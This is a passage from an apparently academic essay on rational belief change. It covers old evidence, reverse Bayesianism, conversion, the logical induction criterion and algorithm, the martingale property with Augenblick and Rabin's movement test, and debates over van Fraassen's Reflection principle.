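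Howson and Garber disagree less than it seems. Howson accepts that Einstein's confidence almost certainly rose because he discovered T, but holds that Mercury's orbit, not T, supported the theory. On this view, the orbit supported general relativity before anyone had done the calculation, but Einstein could not rationally rely on that support until he had done it. As in Nadia's case, the view that the support was there all along is better for judging the result afterwards, while a credence in T is more useful for deciding whether to calculate. *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* offers another solution, based on a divided mind like the one in Elga and Rayo's model, and notes that this solution is similar to Garber's.

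In *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, Eva and Hartmann (2019) propose that a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that it is the only way to account for what they know. If so, it should lose support when they think of another way.

### Thinking of a new possibility

Omar has a damp patch on his bedroom ceiling. His credence is 0.7 that a leaking pipe caused it and 0.3 that rain is coming through the roof. While brushing his teeth, he realizes it could be condensation. This is awareness growth. Conditionalization cannot describe it, because condensation was never on Omar's list of possibilities and his credences in the other causes already add up to 1.

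The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases called reverse Bayesianism. A person gives the new possibility some credence and reduces their credences in the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between those stay the same. If Omar gives condensation 0.4, he has 0.6 left for the other two causes. His credence in the pipe becomes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and in the roof 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The ratio is still 7 to 3, which makes sense because thinking of condensation gave him no information about whether pipes leak more often than roofs. The name fits because ordinary conditionalization undoes the change. If a plumber later rules out condensation, Omar divides both numbers by 0.6 and returns to 0.7 and 0.3.

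The rule does not determine the 0.4. Omar could give condensation 0.01 and hardly change his mind about the pipe, or give it 0.9 and almost abandon the pipe explanation, and keep the ratio at 7 to 3 either way. The rule therefore places no limit on how much a new idea can change a person's beliefs. Someone could follow it even while giving condensation a high credence only because he hopes not to pay a plumber.

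One remedy is for Omar to keep some credence in reserve for causes he has not thought of. In *Rationality*, Dormandy (2012) calls this the usual Bayesian answer to the problem of new theories and remarks that only a very dogmatic person would keep nothing in reserve. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed the idea into a theory that also deals with old evidence. When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, she takes its starting credence from the reserve and keeps the ratios between her credences in the old hypotheses unchanged. Facts she already knew can then count for or against the new hypothesis.

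Suppose Omar had noticed weeks ago that the patch grows on cold, dry nights. This pattern would be equally unlikely with a leaking pipe and with a damaged roof, so it did not help him choose between them. He also could not count it in favour of an unnamed cause, because he had no idea how probable the pattern would be given "something I haven't thought of". Once he thinks of condensation, he can use the fact. For simplicity, the table gives condensation his entire reserve of 0.1.

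| Cause | Credence before using the pattern | Probability of the pattern | Product | Credence after using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.42 |
| Roof | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.18 |
| Condensation | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 0.15, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Omar can now partly justify his 0.4, because condensation explains the cold nights six times better than the other causes do. But he still had to choose the 0.1 he started with. If he had started with 0.02, he would have ended with about 0.11.

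### When the old ratios should change

Reverse Bayesianism also fails in some cases because it keeps ratios that ought to change. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson describe a person whose partner claims to be working late but turns up at the house of the person's best friend. The person thinks the two are probably having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This should reduce the person's credence in an affair relative to friendship, because friendship can now explain both the visit and the lie. The party is a new version of the friendship hypothesis that fits the known facts much better, not a separate rival to the old hypotheses, as condensation was for Omar.

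Anna Mahtani shows that it can be impossible to keep the ratios between all your existing credences when you notice a new possibility. Suppose you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also have credence 0.5 that the singer is a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant, and you give credence 0.2 to that person being the singer. If you keep the ratio between Bob and the landlord, each gets 0.4. But your credence that the singer is a tenant is now 0.6, so the ratio between "a tenant" and "the landlord" has changed from 1:1 to 3:2. If you keep that ratio at 1:1 instead, the landlord gets 0.5 and Bob gets 0.3, so the ratio between them changes.

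You could avoid the conflict by applying the rule only to Bob and the landlord, who are particular people, and not to the description "a tenant". This seems right here, but the rule doesn't specify which claims it applies to, so you have to judge whether the new idea affects the comparison between the old possibilities. It does in the case of the affair and the friendship, but not in the case of the pipe and the roof.

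### Can a new idea be evidence?

Omar's change of mind would fit the norm that credences should change only in response to new evidence if grasping a proposition for the first time counted as gaining evidence. Dormandy argues that it can, because coming to understand a proposition is an experience that presents the proposition to the mind, much as seeing rain presents the proposition that it is raining. On this view, a person who gains evidence first assigns a credence to the proposition she has received and then conditionalizes. Bayesians have written a great deal about conditionalizing but little about how to assign the first credence.

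Dormandy does not think people may choose any credence they like. Someone who seems to see rain, and has no other relevant information, should not have a very low credence that it is raining. Someone forced by brainwashers to stare for days at sentences expressing a claim may have no reason to change her credence in it. Dormandy offers no formula for the right credence and denies that a credence must come from a formula to be rational.

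The comparison with rain has a weakness, however. Seeing rain is evidence of rain because people see it much more often when it is raining than when it is not. But Omar would probably have thought of condensation while brushing his teeth whatever had caused the patch. The likelihood ratio of his having the idea is therefore close to 1, so the idea alone should not favour condensation over the pipe. It only gave him a new possibility to consider. He had reason to take that possibility seriously because it fitted the cold nights, which he already knew about. He discovered this fit by thinking, much as Einstein discovered that his theory fitted Mercury's orbit.

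### Conversion

A new idea sometimes changes nearly everything a person believes about a subject. Bas van Fraassen argues that Bayesian theory does not allow for rational conversions of this kind, whether scientific or religious. A convert can make sense of her old view and approves of having left it, although the new view seemed absurd or even unintelligible to her before the conversion. Van Fraassen objects that a person who always conditionalizes can never be surprised in this way, because her old opinions and new experience together determine what she will think.

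Dormandy replies that this is true only if the convert must have had credences conditional on the new evidence before she received it. If she can form them when the evidence arrives, she can still conditionalize. In one example, a man is certain that he will not be content unless he becomes a chief executive. Then he holds his new baby, an experience he could not have imagined, and finds that he is already content. He forms new opinions about how this experience bears on his ambitions, and uses them to update his beliefs. Holding the baby is a new observation, but Dormandy allows the same steps when someone comes to grasp a theory by thinking hard about it.

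So a Bayesian can model a wholesale conversion, but this does not show that the conversion was rational. If a convert may choose both her credence in the new idea and her opinions about what follows from it at the moment of conversion, she can describe almost any change of mind as conditionalization. Her later approval does not show that the conversion was rational either, because she judges it by her new opinions, as she would if she had converted out of wishful thinking. Dormandy accepts that van Fraassen's two features are not sufficient for a rational conversion.

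Known facts can provide a better test. Suppose a geologist comes to understand a theory that had never occurred to her and gives it a credence of 0.01. She then sees that the facts she has taught for twenty years are, taken together, a thousand times more probable on this theory than on her old one. Her odds on the new theory rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, and her credence rises to 0.91, although she has observed nothing new. Her colleagues can check whether the facts really fit as well as she thinks. They may find it harder to agree on what her starting credence should have been. If it had been 0.00001, the same facts would have raised it only to about 0.01.

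## Logical induction: probabilities for claims not yet proved

Nadia, the physicist and the geologist all needed credences in things they had not yet worked out, such as the result of a calculation or how well a theory fits the facts. The rules described so far cover how to change such credences but hardly restrict the credences they start with. Mathematicians have the same problem with conjectures. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. Garrabrant and colleagues asked how much more confident this proof should make someone in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs are only two apart. They proposed a standard for credences in unproved claims, called the logical induction criterion, and an algorithm that meets it.

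### Earlier attempts

Logicians have assigned probabilities to mathematical sentences since at least the 1950s. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described assignments, which logicians call coherent, that obey the laws of probability and give every theorem probability 1. They suit a reasoner who has had unlimited time to think and can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that no computer program can calculate a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic. If one could, a program could also go through the sentences and declare each one true or false, always choosing an answer that has positive probability in combination with its earlier answers. It would then give consistent answers to every question in arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules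 out. A program can at most produce a series of estimates for each sentence that approach a coherent assignment, without ever showing how close they are.

Abram Demski proposed a method of this kind in 2012. It draws computer programs at random, favouring short ones, and reads their output as claims about mathematics. It keeps a program's claims if they seem consistent with the axioms and the claims it has already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that the method ends up keeping it. Nobody can check consistency completely, so the method looks for contradictions with short proofs first and allows longer proofs over time.

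A method for assigning credences can be certain to get them right eventually and still give absurd ones until then. For example, a reasoner who gives every claim credence 0 until someone proves it will end up with credence 1 in every theorem. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, point out that a method can be coherent in the limit and still give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds a proof. The probability could be 0.9 one day and 0.1 the next for no reason. Such a method would be useless to Nadia, who needs a sensible credence before she calculates.

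*Inductive Coherence* also requires a method to learn certain patterns before it can prove them, for instance that exactly one of three claims is always true. But a method can meet this requirement without giving a 10% chance to the claim that a particular distant digit of pi is a 7. A separate method could learn such frequencies, but it was not clear how to combine the two methods. Logical induction learns both the patterns and the frequencies.

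### A market in mathematical claims

The betting argument for the laws of probability is too strict for a bounded reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows even one theorem that the reasoner does not know can sell her a bet she is sure to lose. Hacking and Ellery Eells both called for a weaker version. Garrabrant and colleagues provide one by limiting the bookmaker's computing power and counting only losses that grow without bound.

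They imagine a market that opens every day. For each sentence in some formal language, the market offers a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credences are the prices, so if her credence in a sentence is 0.75, she will buy or sell its shares at 75 cents. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

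The traders are computer programs. Each day a trader submits a rule that determines how many shares it will buy or sell at any given prices. On day n, it must produce the rule in less time than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰. Traders therefore get more time every day, but not enough to try every possible proof of length n, because the number of such proofs grows exponentially.

Nobody knows yet which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares and cash under every combination of truth values that the list of theorems has not ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. The logical induction criterion is that no trader of this kind exploits the market. A reasoner whose credences meet it is a logical inductor.

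Suppose the price of "1+1=2" is always 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day.

| Day | Total spent | Lowest possible value of the shares | Lowest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.50 | $0 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | $10 | $5 |
| 100 | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |

The trader never risks more than $4.50 and its profit grows without limit, so these prices violate the criterion. If the price had risen to $1 soon after the proof appeared, the profit would have stopped growing, so this trader would not have exploited the market. A logical inductor may lose some money to traders who know more, but it can't keep losing money to the same strategy forever.

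Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable, but neither A nor B is. If shares in A cost 20 cents and shares in B cost 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once "A or B" has been proved, the shares are worth at least $10 together.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

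MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader whose rule it can read in advance. Suppose the rule is to buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence when the price is p dollars, and to sell if this number is negative. MarketMaker looks for a fixed point, which is a price that stays the same when the trader's order is added to it, with 0 and 1 as the lowest and highest prices allowed. At a price of 0.2, the trader would order 0.4 shares and the sum would be 0.6, so 0.2 is not a fixed point. The fixed point is 0.6, where the trader orders nothing. At any fixed point, the trader either stays out of the market, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it cannot make a profit.

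A trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices still exist if orders change continuously with prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues require this of traders. Otherwise, a trader could profit at any price from a sentence that means "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". It would buy below 50 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell at 50 cents or above, when it is false.

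MarketMaker searches through lists of prices until it finds one so close to a fixed point that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. That is at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and less than $1 in total, however long trading continues.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget and scales down the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than the budget, whichever of the remaining combinations of truth values is correct. If the trader would never have lost that much, Budgeter leaves the orders unchanged.

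TradingFirm combines all the traders into one. It lists every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that does not finish in time places no orders that day. TradingFirm adds one trader from the list each day and runs it with every budget of a whole number of dollars. It divides the orders of the kth trader with budget b by 2^(k + b), so the third trader with a budget of $2 trades at 1/32 of its full size. These divisions keep the traders' combined losses from ever exceeding $2.

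Now suppose some trader could exploit the market. Its losses are limited, so with a large enough budget it would trade as usual and make unlimited profit. TradingFirm would make a fixed fraction of that profit, which is also unlimited, and its other traders together could lose at most $2, so TradingFirm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets prices against TradingFirm each day so that it can never gain as much as $1. Therefore, no trader can exploit the market.

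The resulting prices are a compromise between the traders. If one trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p and another orders 3 × (0.8 − p), their orders cancel out at a price of 0.75, which is closer to the valuation of the trader with the larger orders. Traders that lose their budgets drop out, and traders that win can place larger orders.

### Digits of pi and patterns without proofs

Most theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. If the credences kept showing a certain fault, an efficient trader could profit from it forever, so the fault must disappear.

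Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of claims that a particular digit of pi is a 7. Traders have time to compute the early digits, so the example uses positions that grow very quickly. The first three are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, the prices of the claims must approach 10 cents. If they stayed at 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling one share in each claim, because it would receive 15 cents per share and pay out 10 cents on average. If they stayed at 5 cents, the trader could profit by buying. When the deductive process eventually settles a particular digit, the price of that claim goes to $1 or $0.

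This result assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits that are more or less likely than the rest to be 7s. If 7s were twice as common at every fifth position on the list, traders would exploit this pattern and the prices would have to adjust. A credence of 10% is right for a reasoner whose computing power gives her no better way to predict the digits.

A logical inductor can also come to believe a claim long before anyone proves it. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input proves the claim for that input, but this might take 1 day for the first input, 10 days for the second, 100 for the third, and so on. On day n, a trader can check the price of the claim that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 for the nth input. If the price is below 99 cents, the trader buys a share, waits for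 the proof, collects a dollar and starts again. It gains more than a cent each time and never risks more than about a dollar. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price on day n must eventually stay at 99 cents or more, even though the proof for the tenth input already takes a billion days.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas, which often came without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

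The credences must also come to respect logical relations between claims. A logical inductor may be unable to predict whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 for some input, but its credences in the three answers must come to add up to about 1. If the program outputs 0 whenever a second program reports an error, the credence in 0 must come to be at least as high as the credence in an error. Noticing such a relation can change many credences at once, even if nobody has proved any of the claims involved.

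The credence in each sentence must also converge to a single value. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share at the low price, sell it at the high one and repeat this forever, without needing a proof. Someone who forever switched between two answers to a mathematical question, the way Fran switches between accounts of Earhart's death, would therefore violate the criterion even if the question had no provable answer.

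*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists twelve properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. They include learning from frequencies and trusting one's own future beliefs. The definition of a logical inductor includes only two of the twelve: a program can compute its credences, and efficient traders cannot exploit them. The other ten follow from these two, which is some evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is.

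### Sentences that no proof will decide

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, a logical inductor's credence in it approaches neither 0 nor 1. The credence acts as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. If that price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total but could accumulate an unlimited number of shares. Because the axioms never refute the sentence, the trader's possible gain would have no limit.

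If the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, the claim that they are consistent is one such sentence. A logical inductor comes to expect any particular search for a contradiction to fail, however long the search, but it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists. Gaifman wanted a reasoner to approach certainty in a general law as more and more of its instances were confirmed. Logical inductors do not always do this, and no computable method can do it while also being coherent in the limit.

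The criterion allows a wide range of credences in an undecidable sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in such a sentence cannot fall below a certain minimum, which is higher for sentences that a short program can produce. There is a similar upper bound near 1. Between these bounds, the algorithm's credence depends on details such as the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders, because the order determines how much weight each trader gets. Two logical inductors with the same axioms may settle on 0.3 and 0.7 for the same undecidable sentence, and no proof from those axioms can show that either is wrong.

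### What the theorems do not guarantee

Most of the guarantees concern the long run and set no deadline. The credence in a provable sentence will eventually stay as close to 1 as anyone likes, but no program can calculate in general how long this will take. If a program could, it could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while checking whether the credence had come as close to 1 as it should have by the calculated time. Logicians have shown that no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic.

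The criterion also doesn't constrain credences on any finite set of days. Someone could set all of a logical inductor's credences to 0 on day 23, and it would still be a logical inductor. A person lives for a finite number of days, so strictly speaking nothing they believe can violate the criterion.

Mercier and colleagues make a criticism that applies to logical induction, although they do not discuss it. Scientists often rely on statistical methods that are exactly right only for infinitely large samples, which is reasonable when the estimates are known to improve quickly enough. When a method's estimates approach the right probability at an unknown rate, Mercier and colleagues conclude that "a miss here is as good as a mile". A defender of logical induction can reply that its credences pick up patterns long before the proofs arrive, which is a stronger guarantee than the older methods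 offered. But the theorems do not establish how long it takes to pick up a pattern either.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. MarketMaker tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it checks every combination of truth values for the sentences that TradingFirm trades. Just 50 sentences have more than a quadrillion combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

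The algorithm also doesn't select which questions to work on. It receives theorems in whatever order the deductive process produces them, whereas Nadia had to work out whether a calculation was worth her time.

Finally, the algorithm gives little insight into how far a particular argument should move a credence, and no figure for how much more confident Zhang's proof should have made anyone in the twin prime conjecture. After a result like Zhang's, the conjecture's price would change because a great many programs had changed their orders. The 2017 paper concedes that this way of updating is not very transparent.

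### What a person can learn from it

People can't run the algorithm, but they can ask whether someone with a simple strategy could keep making money from their credences. Suppose Ines, a mathematician, gives credence 0.9 to any conjecture that strikes her as elegant. Other people have settled fifty of these conjectures, and thirty were true. Someone who had sold her, for 90 cents each, a ticket on every conjecture that paid $1 if it was true would have received $45 and paid out $30. Ines should give her next elegant conjecture a credence closer to 0.6, unless she can explain why it is more likely to be true than the others were. Fifty conjectures are too few to violate the criterion, but the reasoning is the same as for the digits of pi.

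Ines can have a reasonable credence in a conjecture without a proof, and she can reasonably change that credence a great deal in an afternoon. She may notice that the conjecture belongs to a family whose members have nearly all turned out to be true, or that it follows from something she already considers likely. To find out whether her changes of mind tend to be good, she needs a record of similar claims that somebody has since settled.

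Philosophical and moral questions rarely provide such a record. Suppose Ines wonders whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died. A deductive process could answer this starting from moral axioms, but people who disagree about the answer will usually disagree about the axioms too, and without agreed axioms a share in the claim never pays out.

Traders could still profit from some faults in Ines's moral credences. If she were more confident that it is always wrong to break a promise than that it is wrong to break a promise to the dead, they could buy shares in the second claim and sell shares in the first. They could also profit if her credences went back and forth forever. But she could avoid both faults whether her credence was 0.2 or 0.8. Her record with elegant conjectures might make her wary of elegant moral theories, but she has no settled moral questions she can use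 to check whether elegance misleads her as often in ethics as in mathematics.

The shares could instead pay out according to what people come to accept after long discussion. The prices would then be predictions of future opinion. If the discussion drifted towards a conclusion that people found convenient, traders that predicted the drift would make money, and the prices would move towards that conclusion whether or not it was true.

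## Why the direction of a change should not be foreseeable

If traders can predict that a price will drift upwards, today's price is too low. Credences seem to work similarly. If Ines expects an evening's thinking to make her more confident in a conjecture, she seems to have a reason to be more confident already. This follows from the laws of probability when the change comes from ordinary evidence, but it needs a separate argument, and has exceptions, when the change comes from thinking.

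### Balancing the possible changes

When Ana posted her letter, her credence that it would get lost was 0.2. She could also work out what she would think two weeks later. She had credence 0.4 that she would hear nothing, and her credence in "lost" would then rise to 0.5. She had credence 0.6 that her friend would reply, and it would then fall to 0. Her expected future credence is the average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities:

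0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2.

This is the credence she already had. The same is true of any hypothesis H and evidence E, because

Pr(H) = Pr(E) × Pr(H given E) + Pr(not E) × Pr(H given not E).

The first product is the probability that H and E are both true, and the second is the probability that H is true and E is not. Together they cover every way H can be true. A person who conditionalizes ends up with one of the two conditional credences, so the right-hand side is also her expected future credence. This equality is called the martingale property, after the mathematical term "martingale" for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

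A person's credence can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, as long as the expected change is zero. Ana's credence had a 0.6 chance of falling by 0.2 and a 0.4 chance of rising by 0.3, and these balance because 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.3. Someone with credence 0.95 in a theory should usually think her credence will probably rise a little, with a small chance that it will fall a lot, but she can't expect it to rise *on average*. In an extreme case given by Garrabrant and colleagues, a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, so she should already believe that Miss Scarlet is guilty.

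### Betting on a change of mind

If a calculation counts as evidence, the same equation applies to it. Nadia's 6%, for example, was the average of the results she thought her calculation might give. But people also change their minds without conditionalizing on anything they could state, and a betting argument applies to those changes too.

Suppose Ines has credence 0.4 in a conjecture but expects her credence to be 0.6, on average, after she sleeps on it. A bookmaker offers her bets at prices she considers fair. Let *c* be her credence tomorrow, whatever it turns out to be.

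| Transaction | Ines receives | Ines pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight, she sells a ticket worth $1 if the conjecture is true | $0.40 | |
| Tonight, she buys a ticket that will pay *c* dollars tomorrow | | $0.60 |
| Tomorrow, the second ticket pays out | *c* | |
| Tomorrow, she buys back the first ticket | | *c* |

She loses 20 cents whether the conjecture is true or false and whatever she thinks tomorrow. If she expected her credence to fall, the bookmaker could reverse every transaction.

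A logical inductor, whose credences are prices that no efficient trader can exploit, can't keep making Ines's mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem they call No Expected Net Update. It covers any list of sentences, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. As the days go on, the gap between the inductor's credence in each day's sentence and the credence it expects to have in that sentence at some chosen later date shrinks toward zero. Otherwise, a trader could repeat the bookmaker's trick forever. Like the other theorems, this one gives no date by which the gap must be small.

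By the Self-Trust theorem, a logical inductor's credence in a claim, given that its later credence will be above 0.95, is roughly at least 0.95. This holds even if the inductor now considers the claim unlikely, so it expects to become confident only for good reasons.

The theorem has to allow for sentences about the inductor's own credences. Suppose a sentence means "tomorrow's credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If tomorrow's credence is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the inductor should not defer to that credence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the theorem with a slightly blurred threshold. The inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability given a later credence of exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 given a later credence extremely close to 0.5, on one side or the other.

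### How often a large change can happen

The martingale property sets no limit on the size of a single change, but it does limit how often large changes can happen. Suppose a person has credence p in a claim and decides to stop thinking about it as soon as her credence reaches q. Let r be the probability that it ever does. Every step has an expected change of zero, so her expected credence when she stops is still p. The cases in which she reaches q contribute at least r × q to that average, and the other cases cannot contribute less than 0. So r × q is at most p, which means that

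r ≤ p/q.

Someone with credence 0.1 in a claim therefore has at most a 10.5% chance of ever reaching 0.95. The limit also applies to falls in credence. If she starts at 0.95, she has at most a 5.6% chance of ever falling to 0.1, because her credence that the claim is false would have to rise from 0.05 to 0.9.

The geologist whose credence in a new theory rose from 0.01 to 0.91 had at most a 1.1% chance of such a change. That is no reason to think she made a mistake. If she considers a hundred theories that each deserve a credence of 0.01, about one should be true, and she would like to find out which. But if her credence rose this much for five of the first twenty, either her initial credences were far too low or she became convinced too easily.

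A credence can also rise steadily without breaking the rule. Suppose Ines has a proof with three unchecked steps and thinks each has an independent 1/2 chance of being sound. Her credence that the whole proof works is 1/8. If the steps pass one after another, her credence rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. But before each check, it is as likely to fall to 0 as to double, so the expected change is zero.

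### Movement and uncertainty

The p/q limit concerns one large change. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a rule that also covers many smaller changes. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at a credence of one half and zero at 0 and 1. If credences have the martingale property, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

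The proof takes a line of algebra. For a change from an old credence to a new one, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(new − old)² − [old(1 − old) − new(1 − new)] = (2 × old − 1) × (old − new).

The person already knows her old credence and expects the new one to equal it on average, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. This is true of every step, and therefore of any series of steps.

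Suppose a person's credence starts at 0.1 and will end at either 0.95 or 0.02. For the average to stay at 0.1, the probability of ending at 0.95 must be 0.086.

| New credence | Probability | Squared change | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.086 | 0.7225 | 0.0475 |
| 0.02 | 0.914 | 0.0064 | 0.0196 |
| Weighted average | | 0.068 | 0.022 |

Her uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and averages 0.022 at the end. The expected fall is 0.068, which equals her expected movement.

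Augenblick and Rabin have to square the changes in credence before adding them up. Otherwise the total would have no limit, because a perfectly rational person's credence can move back and forth in tiny steps that add up to any distance. The expected total of the squared changes can't exceed the initial uncertainty.

This helps explain why Tom seems fine and Fran doesn't, even to a critic who knows nothing about Earhart. Suppose each has credence 0.9 in one account of Earhart's death and 0.1 in the other, and swaps them at each change of mind. Each swap is a movement of 0.8², or 0.64. Tom's single swap had a chance of up to one in nine, which is unremarkable. Fran's 29 swaps in June add up to 18.56, although her uncertainty at the start was only 0.09. Since movement is never negative, if it averages at most 0.09, the chance that it reaches 18.56 is less than one in 200.

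### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their rule to three data sets. In the first, 3,408 volunteers gave nearly 600,000 probability estimates for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their estimates moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess. Excess movement also seems to be a lasting trait, since people whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of estimates.

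The second set came from the baseball website Fangraphs, whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. Its probabilities moved about 7% *less* than they should have. The algorithm relies on how often teams won from similar positions in the past, and those records may be out of date or leave out relevant details.

The third set covered more than 280,000 sporting events on Betfair, a British betting exchange. Movement in the prices was 4.6% too high, but only 1.2% too high once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The market came much closer to the rule than the individual forecasters did, though the forecasters were predicting different events.

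The forecasters could follow the news, so their excess movement is weak evidence about what people do when they only think. They may also have moved too much because they overreacted to each piece of news, or because they gave too little weight to what they believed before. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people treat their own thoughts in the same way, long reflection on many minor considerations should move their beliefs too much.

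The rule detects credences that tend to move back towards one half, or away from it, but it can miss motivated drift because it cannot detect a fault in a change that starts at one half. If someone's credence in the answer she liked always went from 0.5 to 0.75, she would pass the test, because her movement and the fall in her uncertainty would both be 0.0625 each time. To catch her, an observer has to check whether her credences rise on average when she likes the conclusion. The Martingale Score for language models likewise tests directly whether changes are predictable.

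### When not to trust a future opinion

So far, the thinker has expected her later opinion to be at least as good as her present one. In 1984 van Fraassen proposed that people should always treat their future opinions this way. His principle, called Reflection, requires that

Pr(A given that my later credence in A will be r) = r.

Anyone who follows it also has the martingale property, because her present credence then equals the average of the credences she might later have.

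*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible because there are so many counterexamples. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts them into six types. The best-known comes from David Christensen, who imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you can fly. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti, but you know that you will later forget this meal and remember only how often you have spaghetti for dinner, which is 10% of the time. Reflection requires you to be 10% confident now that there is spaghetti on your plate.

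Briggs adds an example that involves no drugs or forgetting. An agnostic is considering studying at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She is 90% confident that studying there would make her believe in God. Her prediction gives her no reason to think that God exists, because she expects her standards to change but does not expect them to improve.

Another example is less convincing. A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has made an important discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reason. Briggs says the scientist should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. But most such discoveries fail, which is already evidence against hers and should lower her confidence today. *Diachronic Dutch Books* also notes that many of Briggs's cases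 need adjusting before they count against Reflection.

The bookmaker's trick works on the person who is about to take LSQ. If her credence that she will be able to fly is 0.01 today and she expects it to be 0.99 tomorrow, she loses 98 cents, even though her credences today are sensible. Briggs concludes that some betting losses reveal incoherence and others only self-doubt, meaning that a person expects to reason badly later. Ines's loss of 20 cents therefore shows a fault either in tonight's credence or in how she will think overnight, but it doesn't show which.

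Briggs replaces Reflection with a qualified version that applies only to someone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, though a person who is nearly certain should come close to following it. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock require less, as their example of Rational Joe shows. Joe sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he can trust his future credences on average because he expects to overestimate its strength as much as he underestimates it. Briggs replies that most people are not like Joe, since they notice faults in themselves that they can't correct.

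In reply to his critics, van Fraassen (1995) compares most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement. He also restates Reflection without relying on betting arguments.

In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) accepts Reflection for changes that the thinker considers improvements, such as learning. For changes she considers harmful, such as forgetting, he says she should defer to her *earlier* opinion, if she can find out what it was. Spohn doubts that any change can be neutral. If a man goes to bed convinced that he will be healthy next year and wakes up equally convinced that he won't be, with no new information, he should regard the change as harmful. Spohn lets the thinker judge which changes are improvements, and leaves open whether hunches and epiphanies count. A person who is proud of her wishful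 thinking could therefore satisfy the principle, and someone else would have to challenge her view that it improves her beliefs.

Neither proposal settles how to treat changes of belief that come from thinking alone. Briggs's version covers conditionalizing on evidence, and Spohn excludes mathematics and other formal subjects. No Expected Net Update and Self-Trust do apply to those subjects, but only for a reasoner that nobody could build in practice.

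### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

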